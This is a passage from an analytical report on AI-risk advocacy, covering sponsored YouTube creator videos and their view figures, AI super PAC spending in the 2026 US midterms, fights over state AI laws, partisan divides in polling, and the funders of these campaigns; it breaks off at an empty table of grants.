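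ControlAI pays established creators directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Each sponsored video got roughly 200 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel. The creators had spent years building their audiences, and YouTube was already recommending their videos to people likely to watch them.

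A sponsored creator may not share the sponsor's beliefs. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, said he took a range of views on AI seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A fan could watch the sponsored episode, then hear Green doubt the sponsor's main claim elsewhere. But a creator who admits doubts may seem more trustworthy than a committed activist.

In the 2025 Harvard survey, only 14% of young people trusted influencers and podcasters for advice on vaccines, compared with 79% for their own doctor and 76% for scientists and researchers. These figures may not apply to AI, which is not a medical question, and people may trust a particular creator they have followed for years much more than influencers in general. Still, the result gives creators a reason to put researchers on screen and explain where their claims come from.

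A video's title and preview image also have a large effect on its reach. Drew Spartz's video on his channel, Species, took off after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in its title. The video's argument stayed the same, so it cannot explain why the video took off. The new title probably made more people click, which would have led YouTube to recommend the video more widely. But Spartz did not test the two titles side by side, and some videos take off late for other reasons. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* describes a more careful method. The team behind AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, used YouTube's tool to show different viewers different titles and preview images, and called this crucial to its success.

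### What do the views prove?

A view shows that someone started a video, not that the person was young, watched to the end, believed the argument or acted on it. One person can also account for several views.

AI in Context has published unusually detailed figures for its videos. By December 2025, its video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. A second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views. The average view lasted for 29% of the first video, or a little over nine minutes, and 35% of the second. Nine minutes is long compared with a campaign ad, but most of the audience probably missed anything near the end, where many videos ask viewers to act.

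The channel's team says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change behaviour. It wants viewers to act on what they learn but is not sure how. ControlAI and the Frame Fellowship have not published their viewers' ages either, though they could easily do so because YouTube gives channel owners an estimated breakdown. Until they do, we can only guess whether creator videos reach young people in particular. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* describes ControlAI's aim as informing the public and lawmakers, with no special emphasis on youth.

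*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that campaigners should judge a video by the actions it leads to, not the minutes people spend watching. For example, it would rank *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, by the small channel Siliconversations, above more widely watched work. Counting actions is a better measure, but it includes some people who would have acted anyway.

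Even a popular video may produce few political results. If one in a thousand viewers of a video with 1.6 million views wrote to a member of parliament, and all of those who wrote lived in Britain, they would send 1,600 emails. lgonza estimates that ControlAI won one parliamentary signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, so the video would gain about one signature. The same video might do more good by prompting a few viewers to join a campaign or change careers, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

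No published randomised experiment has tested whether the safety creators' videos change young people's views or actions. Blue Rose's experiments included AI videos but measured support for Democrats. *Paper summary* describes an older study of whether age affected how Americans and Dutch people responded to articles and videos about extinction. The study had no comparison group.

A campaign could test a safety video on people aged 18 to 29 by paying a random half to watch it and the other half to watch an unrelated video by the same creator. It would then survey both groups a month later and give everyone a personal link for contacting their representative. If 1% of the comparison group used the link, the test would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. The test would still overstate the effect of a video that people have to choose to watch, but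 its results would be more useful than view counts.

### What climate campaigns achieved

Research on young climate activists suggests that they can influence older people. In *The Power of Youth*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2022) studied the Fridays for Future school strikes in Germany. They combined mobile phone data with records of nearly 4,000 protests to estimate how many people from each county took part. The Green Party's share of the vote rose more in counties with higher participation, even though most of the protesters were too young to vote.

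Counties with many protesters may already have been shifting toward green politics. Fabel and colleagues used several statistical methods to deal with this, but could not assign protests at random. Their survey data suggest that children changed their parents' attitudes, and that politicians' posts and local news coverage also contributed.

An experiment in North Carolina suggests that children can persuade their parents. *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2019) compared families whose children had taken specially designed climate lessons at school with families whose children had not. The parents of children who took the lessons became more concerned about climate change. The effect was largest among fathers and conservative parents, who had been the least concerned at the start.

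Gallup found that 59% of school students had discussed AI with their parents, and 83% of those had talked about how it might affect the world. A campaign could give students something specific to raise at home, which might reach conservative parents who would ignore an activist. But parents may know much more about AI than the parents in Lawson's study knew about climate science, and most are already worried about it, so their children may be less able to change their minds.

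The German result may be harder to repeat. The strikers protested repeatedly in public, while most people watch AI videos alone. German voters moved by the strikes could also vote for a party known mainly for its environmental policies. Young Americans worried about AI have no such party, and the bills campaigners want them to support differ from state to state.

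## Have these campaigns changed elections or laws?

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, rival AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates for Congress. Democrats won both houses. In close races, the candidates these groups supported mostly won if they were Democrats and lost if they were Republicans, whatever their position on AI, so it is hard to find a race where arguments about AI clearly changed the winner.

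### The two networks and their allies

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and one national law to override state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, Gage reports. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

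The Public First network wants stronger safeguards and supports the two parties through two groups, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Another AI company, Anthropic, gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The network's allies included You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Two left-wing populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focused on defeating candidates they considered too close to the industry.

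The industry's side spent less than its opponents. Gage used federal filings up to 6 November to count $27.9 million for Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups together. Three days earlier, White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million across 68 seats, including $50.2 million that helped Democrats. The totals probably differ because the counts include different groups, and the committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, could change both. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

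### Advertisements that left out AI

Much of this advertising did not mention AI. Before a Republican primary in Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune reports that the ad referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China". Another American Mission ad listed Jessica Steinmann's support for "American innovation", law enforcement and a lower cost of living. Both candidates won their primaries. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober.

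These ads were tailored to Republican primary voters but did not try to persuade them about AI. The Tribune links the omission to polls showing that most voters are sceptical of AI. Gober's victory may have given the industry an ally in Congress, but it is not evidence that voters in the district wanted lighter regulation.

The safety network's policy goals don't fully explain which candidates it supported. Public First Action wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. But Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican supported by Defending Our Values, told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state laws that burden AI companies. If Mealer had won in November, the network would have gained a congresswoman who disagreed with it on one of its main goals.

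In July 2026 Public First Action began a $15 million campaign supporting Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. The first ads cost more than $7 million and featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley does not face re-election until 2030, so the ads about him could not have helped him win a race in November. They make more sense as a reward, and as a way to show other Republicans that supporting safeguards brings favourable publicity. Their success therefore depends on what Republican lawmakers do next.

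WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future had also funded a committee backing Donalds, so either network could have counted a win for him as its own.

Some industry allies did mention AI and linked its regulation to politicians their audience disliked. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

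Voters also heard about AI from the candidates. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Any change in voters' views of AI could have come from those ads, the news or higher electricity bills, as well as from the super PACs.

### The races with the most AI money

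The table shows some of the races in which AI groups spent the most. The general election figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the New York figures from the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and the figures for Foushee's primary from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The table lists the Alliance for a Better Future on the industry's side, as Gage does.

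| Race | Safety and populist groups | Industry groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Nearly $19 million for Alex Bores | $8 million against Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | – | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | – | Foushee won |
| Colorado 8th district | $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) or against his opponent | – | Rutinel won |
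| North Carolina 1st district | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 for Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Michigan, Senate | – | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | – | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | – | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

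The AI industry group Leading the Future tried to defeat Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, in his run for Congress. He came a close second in June, even though the safety side spent more than twice as much as the industry. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss did not give the industry a friendlier member of Congress.

Bores said the contest had shown that an apparently minor issue was "at the forefront" of politics. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic of Leading the Future who thought the group's silence after the vote showed that it knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Bores and the critic both had reasons to play down the industry's success. Attack ads may have hurt Bores while making him better known, and the result alone cannot show which effect was larger.

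Foushee's primary is a more likely case of AI money changing a result. She led by little more than 1,000 votes after the first count. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that an average ad wins one vote for every $200 spent, and at that rate $1.6 million would have won her about 8,000 votes. Money spent in a single district probably wins fewer because the same people see the ads repeatedly, but about an eighth of that effect would have covered her lead. This does not show that her position on AI won those votes, because the same money spent praising her record on healthcare might have done as much.

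Party explains how Public First's candidates did in November better than AI policy does. Across the country, its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, although it had chosen both groups for their views on AI. The Florida race between Jared Moskowitz and Scott Singer offers a rough check on this. The industry's Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, a Democrat, and the safety network's Public First backed Singer, a Republican. Moskowitz won.

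### Why win rates mislead

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First Action had lost only one of 11 races, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. The two networks wanted different laws, but both could do well because they often chose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

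Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, shows how much this choice can inflate a record. Its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92% in the midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. For AI and cryptocurrency groups combined, safe races made up 61% of those they entered but only 18% of their spending.

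When a group backs a candidate who was already likely to win, the victory is not evidence that its ads persuaded anyone. The group may still have good reasons to back that candidate, such as gaining access to a future member of Congress or rewarding one who has already helped.

Leading the Future's record is weaker in general elections than in primaries. Gage counts three competitive races in which it backed Republicans, and it lost all three. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one competitive race, so the record depends on how an analyst defines "competitive". There is also little evidence to judge by, since Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

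The populist groups' perfect record is no easier to interpret. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's in the general election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the 11 victories involved ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. If each of the nine Republicans had an 85% chance of losing without these groups' involvement, the chance that all nine would lose was about one in four.

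The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so a swing towards his party does not explain his loss. His defeat may be the populists' most informative result, but candidates lose for many reasons, and one race is not enough to establish that attacks over AI contributed.

### Did AI decide any votes?

Commentators disagreed about AI's part in the Democratic victory. Hashim argues that AI did not decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that AI probably touched on issues that did, such as the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the rich.

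Others give AI a larger role. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape important races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about technology. Koebler (2026) goes further in *'There Is One Fight'*, calling the election a "wholesale rejection" of Silicon Valley's worldview.

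Politicians drew conclusions that suited their own proposals. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a federal AI bill, argues that voters backed guardrails (Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Trump's former press secretary, Sean Spicer, agrees that his party lost ground on the issue and recommends turning Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer (2026), *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). They agree across party lines, but each would find it easier to promote a new law if AI had cost Republicans votes.

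Local ballot measures provide the strongest evidence that AI decided some votes, because voters were deciding on data centres rather than choosing between parties. Communities voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But a person may oppose a data centre because of its electricity use, water use or noise without having an opinion on whether AI could escape human control. Opponents also tend to organise these votes where they expect to win, so the 41 places may not represent the country.

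The evidence for congressional races is weaker. Most voters in the exit poll called AI and data centres an important factor, but a Democrat who cared deeply about AI would usually have voted for the Democratic candidate anyway. The poll did not measure whether AI led people to switch candidates or to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home. Hashim's conclusion fits the evidence best, though AI could have decided a few close races that no one can identify.

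### The fight over state AI laws

Since 2025, the AI industry's allies have tried several times to stop US states from regulating AI. Their first attempt was a ban that Senator Ted Cruz put into a budget bill and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. This is the industry's most lopsided defeat in Congress, so campaigners have an interest in claiming credit for it.

Several of the best-known campaigns cannot take credit for the Senate's July 2025 vote because they began after it. These include Humans First, Leading the Future, which launched a month after the vote, and Public First, which launched several months after it.

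The campaigns that did take part included appeals to conservatives by the Institute for Family Studies and by state officials such as Angela Paxton and Sarah Huckabee Sanders. These arguments gave Republican senators a reason to oppose the industry without going against their other beliefs.

But Republican senators already had reasons to vote the same way. Many have long defended the powers of the states, and governors had their own authority to protect. The size of the vote also makes the cause harder to identify. Only one senator voted the other way, so comparing the votes of senators who heard a particular argument with the votes of those who did not can't show whether it mattered. Some senators who had wanted the ban also evidently voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would fail.

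The senators' earlier positions are more useful than the final vote for judging whether the campaigns had any influence. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it shortly before the vote. Researchers could use her office's letters, meetings and messages from those days to learn which campaigns reached her and what she asked them. They would still have to separate the campaigns' influence from her older interest in the issue, since Tennessee already had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations and the ban might have weakened it.

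After the defeat, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them (Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026). The White House then asked Congress for a national law that would override state ones. It also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his race in June despite having defied the White House on AI.

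By this stage both super PAC networks were involved, with Leading the Future supporting a single national law and Public First Action opposing a freeze on state laws. Experts interviewed by The Texas Tribune disagreed about how such groups affect legislation. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, said the money would "absolutely" influence Congress. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thought lawmakers might fear angering a group that could spend against them. Brian Roberts, a professor of government, said the groups mostly help elect "kindred spirits" who already agree with them.

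Roberts's account fits the Texas primaries, where American Mission chose candidates who already favoured the industry. Vandewalker's is harder to check because lawmakers rarely announce that they have decided not to introduce a bill. The writer Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. If so, researchers measuring the effect of the $8 million spent against Bores would need to count how many other state legislators withdrew or weakened AI bills after learning about the spending.

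The elections may now affect the law more than the campaigns did. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass tough safety standards that override fewer state laws, partly because Democrats have large majorities and partly because members will fear Leading the Future less. Democrats would have those majorities even if AI groups had spent nothing. If such a law passes, campaigners can claim some influence over its wording, as ControlAI can with the bill it drafted in Britain, but much less over the majority that made it possible.

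### What a credible test would need

A super PAC could measure its effect on votes by choosing at random where to advertise. It could run an ad about AI in some areas, an ad for the same candidate on another subject in others, and no ad in the rest. Comparing the first two groups would show which subject won more votes, and comparing either with the third would show whether the advertising won any.

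Such a test needs many areas because their votes differ for other reasons. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d percentage points between two groups, the number of areas needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²,

where s is the typical variation between areas, in percentage points, after taking past results into account. If s is three points and the ad changes the vote by one, each group needs about 140 areas, or 420 for all three. The United States has only about 210 television markets, so the campaign would have to use mail or online ads, which can reach individual postcodes. Field experiments have often found effects well below one point, and detecting half a point would take four times as many areas.

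The ads might make people worry more about AI without changing their views on regulation, or change those views without changing their votes. Surveying the same voters before, during and after the campaign would show whether their worry, views and votes changed. But the surveys alone cannot separate the effects of the ads from those of other events, so researchers should recruit the voters from each of the randomly chosen groups of areas.

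An effect on laws is easier to test in the states, which have more than 7,000 legislators, than in Congress, which has only 535 voting members. Public First Action could list several hundred Republican state legislators who are undecided about AI, run ads praising safeguards in a random half of their districts, and compare how many in each group later sponsor or vote for a safety bill. The districts would have to be far enough apart that legislators in the comparison group did not see the ads, though they might still hear about them from colleagues.

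The AI groups chose their races for strategic reasons, so their spending was not a scientific experiment in whether money could sway these races, though an observer told Michigan Public it was "a real experiment". None of the post-election analyses uses randomised advertising or a panel that followed voters through the campaign. Campaigns often test their ads privately, so Leading the Future or Public First may have better, unpublished evidence.

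## Can targeting make AI a partisan issue?

Targeted campaigns could help make AI a partisan issue if voters come to see the cause as belonging to one party. The evidence is indirect and comes from polls, votes on state AI laws, and earlier issues such as climate change. By September 2026 Democrats were more alarmed about AI than Republicans, although large majorities of both wanted safety to come before innovation.

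### How an issue becomes partisan

Most voters never read a bill, so they often judge it by who supports it, which political scientists call taking a cue. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students about generous and strict welfare policies. Liberal students favoured even a strict policy when told that Democrats supported it, and conservative students favoured even a generous one when told that Republicans did.

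Voters also take cues from politicians they dislike, as happened with climate change. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, slightly under half of each party's supporters said global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

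In a 2021 article, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with news coverage from the same years. They linked the growth of Republican scepticism about climate change to messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. Republicans may therefore have become more sceptical partly because prominent Democrats took up the issue. Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot* blames oil and coal companies, which argued that other countries would burn the fuel if the United States did not. AI companies' allies now make a similar argument about China.

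A joint appeal from both parties did not stop the partisan division over climate change. In 2008 the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared together in an ad calling for action on climate change, for a group that Al Gore had founded. Three years later, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Gingrich described the ad as one of the dumbest things he had done.

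### Which AI bills divided state legislators

Jacobson and colleagues examined why some early state AI laws split the parties and others did not. They traced the debates over laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

| State and year | What the law did | Party support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
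| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviewed their video interviews | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that relied only on AI to pick interviewees report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their use of AI and report the results | Democrats for, Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans split |

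Arguments about racial bias tended to divide the parties. Idaho's bill was first meant to address such bias, and opponents denied the problem existed. Its Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the bill passed easily. In Colorado, the debate over insurance stayed focused on racial discrimination and ended in a party-line vote.

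Who testified may have mattered too. Ten insurance associations opposed Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, twelve consumer, civil rights and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, but it restricted public bodies instead of private businesses, which could explain their votes just as well. Jacobson and colleagues studied too few laws to separate these explanations, and they did not study failed bills, where party conflict may have been worse.

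They also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited replied, giving 129 responses from 44 states. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more over what to do, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to looser oversight. On AI in policing, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a difference between the parties is roughly 18 points. The survey could detect those two gaps but could easily have missed smaller ones.

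Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more readily when AI seems to pose a new problem than when it seems to worsen an old dispute. This should worry campaigners who tailor messages by tying AI to subjects on which the parties already disagree, as Geoffrey Miller does when he compares AI systems to immigrants and Blue Rose does in its script about billionaires. Loss of control over AI is closer to a new problem, so a message about it may divide people less, even if it ranks low in message tests.

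Agreement between the parties may also last only while the proposed rules are modest. In Illinois, Republicans accepted a requirement to notify applicants, but some rejected a requirement to report data. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans support weak rules to prevent stricter ones, while some Democrats support weak rules as a first step towards stricter ones. Both groups could vote for an AI transparency law and then disagree over compulsory licences.

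### What an experiment in three countries found

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examines whether political arguments about AI and automation polarize people. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three randomly assigned groups each read a different statement by a fictitious politician, which was either optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the effect on jobs and the economy. A fourth group read no statement, and 64% of that group wanted politicians to intervene.

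The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. For example, the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic.

Wanting action did not make participants more willing to sign a petition. They could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced one, and the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on their willingness to sign any of them. The other two statements lowered it by 3 to 3.5 points. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared.

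The experiment suggests that arguments about AI and jobs don't automatically divide left and right. It provides little evidence about the effect of party cues, because the researchers varied the argument but not the politician's party. They report that political statements reduced "polarization", meaning that fewer people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. They also ran the study when party leaders seldom discussed AI, which was no longer true in the United States two years later.

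### Do separate campaigns unite or divide?

Separate campaigns can let politicians support the same position without adopting each other's beliefs. When the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, Republicans could vote against it to defend states' powers, while Democrats could do so to restrain large companies.

Targeted messages risk backfiring when people in the other party hear them. As a made-up example, suppose a tailored message raises support by four points in the party it targets, while a shared message raises it by three points in both. If hearing the other party's version lowers a person's support by five points, tailoring does better only while fewer than one in five people hear that version. A campaign that wants to tailor its messages therefore needs to measure both the backlash and how far each message spreads.

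The messenger probably does more than the argument to make AI a partisan issue. A Democrat may be indifferent to an ad about family and faith but object to one that praises Trump. Organisations that take on a party identity also find it hard to work together afterwards, as Humans First found when its attempt to unite left and right broke up within weeks. Campaigners can reduce the risk by giving each party's supporters different reasons to back the cause, without telling them that it will hurt the other party.

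### The "doomer" label and cues from party leaders

Opponents of AI regulation often call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers", which makes them sound like a faction. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and publicly warned of AI's dangers. According to Talking Points Memo, Trump's adviser David Sacks told Fox News that this was "a well-orchestrated media op" to bring about a government takeover of AI. Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. The same month Barack Obama urged Democrats in Congress to offer a clear plan on AI, and said he would make it central if he were running for president.

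Republican voters had apparently not followed Trump's lead. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, a few days after his remarks. Among Republicans, 73% prioritized safety and 18% prioritized innovation. While 77% of them approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure about it.

One reason may be that many had not noticed his position. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, and 28% thought he put safety first. If more of them learn his position, some may change their minds about AI, and others may think less of his policy. The poll has no earlier wave for comparison and did not test the word "doomer". To measure the label's effect, researchers could describe the same campaigners as "doomers" to one random group and as "safety researchers" to another, then ask both groups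 about the same bill.

### One platform for left and right

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has tried to avoid separate camps by getting the left and right to agree on one text. Its head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this "is the only issue where you've got Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader" on the same side, and also named Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders.

FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark invited nobody from the AI industry to the New Orleans meeting in January 2026. An FLI director told The Verge that companies tend to dominate such discussions because of their size and money. At least 94% of attendees approved each position in the resulting declaration. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union and helped draft the text, thought that lawmakers who could ignore her union alone would get nervous if churches and conservatives joined it.

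The Pro-Human AI Declaration has 33 principles, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). They include off-switches for powerful systems, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The declaration also repeats FLI's earlier demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence. By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

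FLI had chosen the guests, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence of how much the left and right agree in general. Its poll of 1,004 likely voters is broader, but respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Eighty percent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Many people might have chosen something in between if the poll had offered it.

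The declaration also left out some of the hardest disputes. It doesn't mention China, and it calls for independent oversight without naming an agency to provide it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and asked in its own statement for stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining. Many conservative signatories would probably have rejected those demands.

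Later campaigns adapted the shared text to particular audiences. Five days after its publication, FLI announced a partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. Ekō, an online petition group, asked the public to sign the declaration. One version of its appeal, *Pro Human Declaration*, accuses Elon Musk and Sam Altman of "infiltrating the highest levels of government". Some Trump supporters could read that as an attack on his administration, even if they agree with every principle in the declaration.

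On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that both attacked the technology industry's power and wanted tougher rules. But Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology.

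Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative, but he also called Trump's "ignorance" about it "truly embarrassing". A Republican watching could have taken the second remark as a reason to ignore the first. Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, then announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon had endorsed the principle behind the bill, but the two lawmakers about to introduce it were leading progressives.

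### Are the parties moving apart?

Party differences on AI appear to have grown between 2025 and late 2026, but mainly on some questions. The table combines polls described earlier with a result from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 | Pew Research Center |
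| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 | Eom and colleagues |
| February–March 2026 | The government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |

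The two questions about risk are the closest to a trend, and the gap is much wider in 2026. However, the pollsters used different wording and samples, so the true change could be much smaller than 22 points. The question about government action may also partly measure opinions of Trump, who led the government.

Party differences don't always grow when AI gets more attention. Among the local officials surveyed before and after ChatGPT's release, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for regulation fell from 32 points to 16, because support rose more among Republicans.

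Concern about China may now divide voters more than the danger of AI does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

Voters did not clearly favor either party on AI before the midterms. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in mid-September, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic one a week later. That could change in 2027, when Democrats control Congress. If they pass a major AI bill with few Republican votes and Trump opposes it, voters will get a much clearer party cue than any advertising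 campaign has given them.

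## Who pays for the campaigns, and how are they evaluated?

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the campaigning about AI risk. They have published a fair amount about where the money goes but much less about what it achieves.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest of these funders. In 2025 it recommended more than $900 million in grants across all its causes, from farm animals to pandemics (job advertisement, *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*). Its AI fund aims to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the fund also pays for work other than campaigns, so its size does not show how much campaigns receive. Coefficient Giving wants to support communications that help the public and decision-makers understand advanced AI. In June 2026 it hired Samantha Wright, who had funded climate communications at another foundation,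 to lead these grants (staff profile, *Samantha Wright*).

Some of its older grants are easier to trace. Open Philanthropy began funding Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of animated explainers, in 2021 and gave it more in 2023. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* records the largest grant, in 2024. The channel's grants total about $2.8 million. Another grant paid for a centre that put journalists in touch with AI safety experts, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

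The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs its own campaigns and pays other organisations to reach particular audiences. FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) and *AI Narrative Project* (2026) give the amounts for three of its grants.

| Funder | Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
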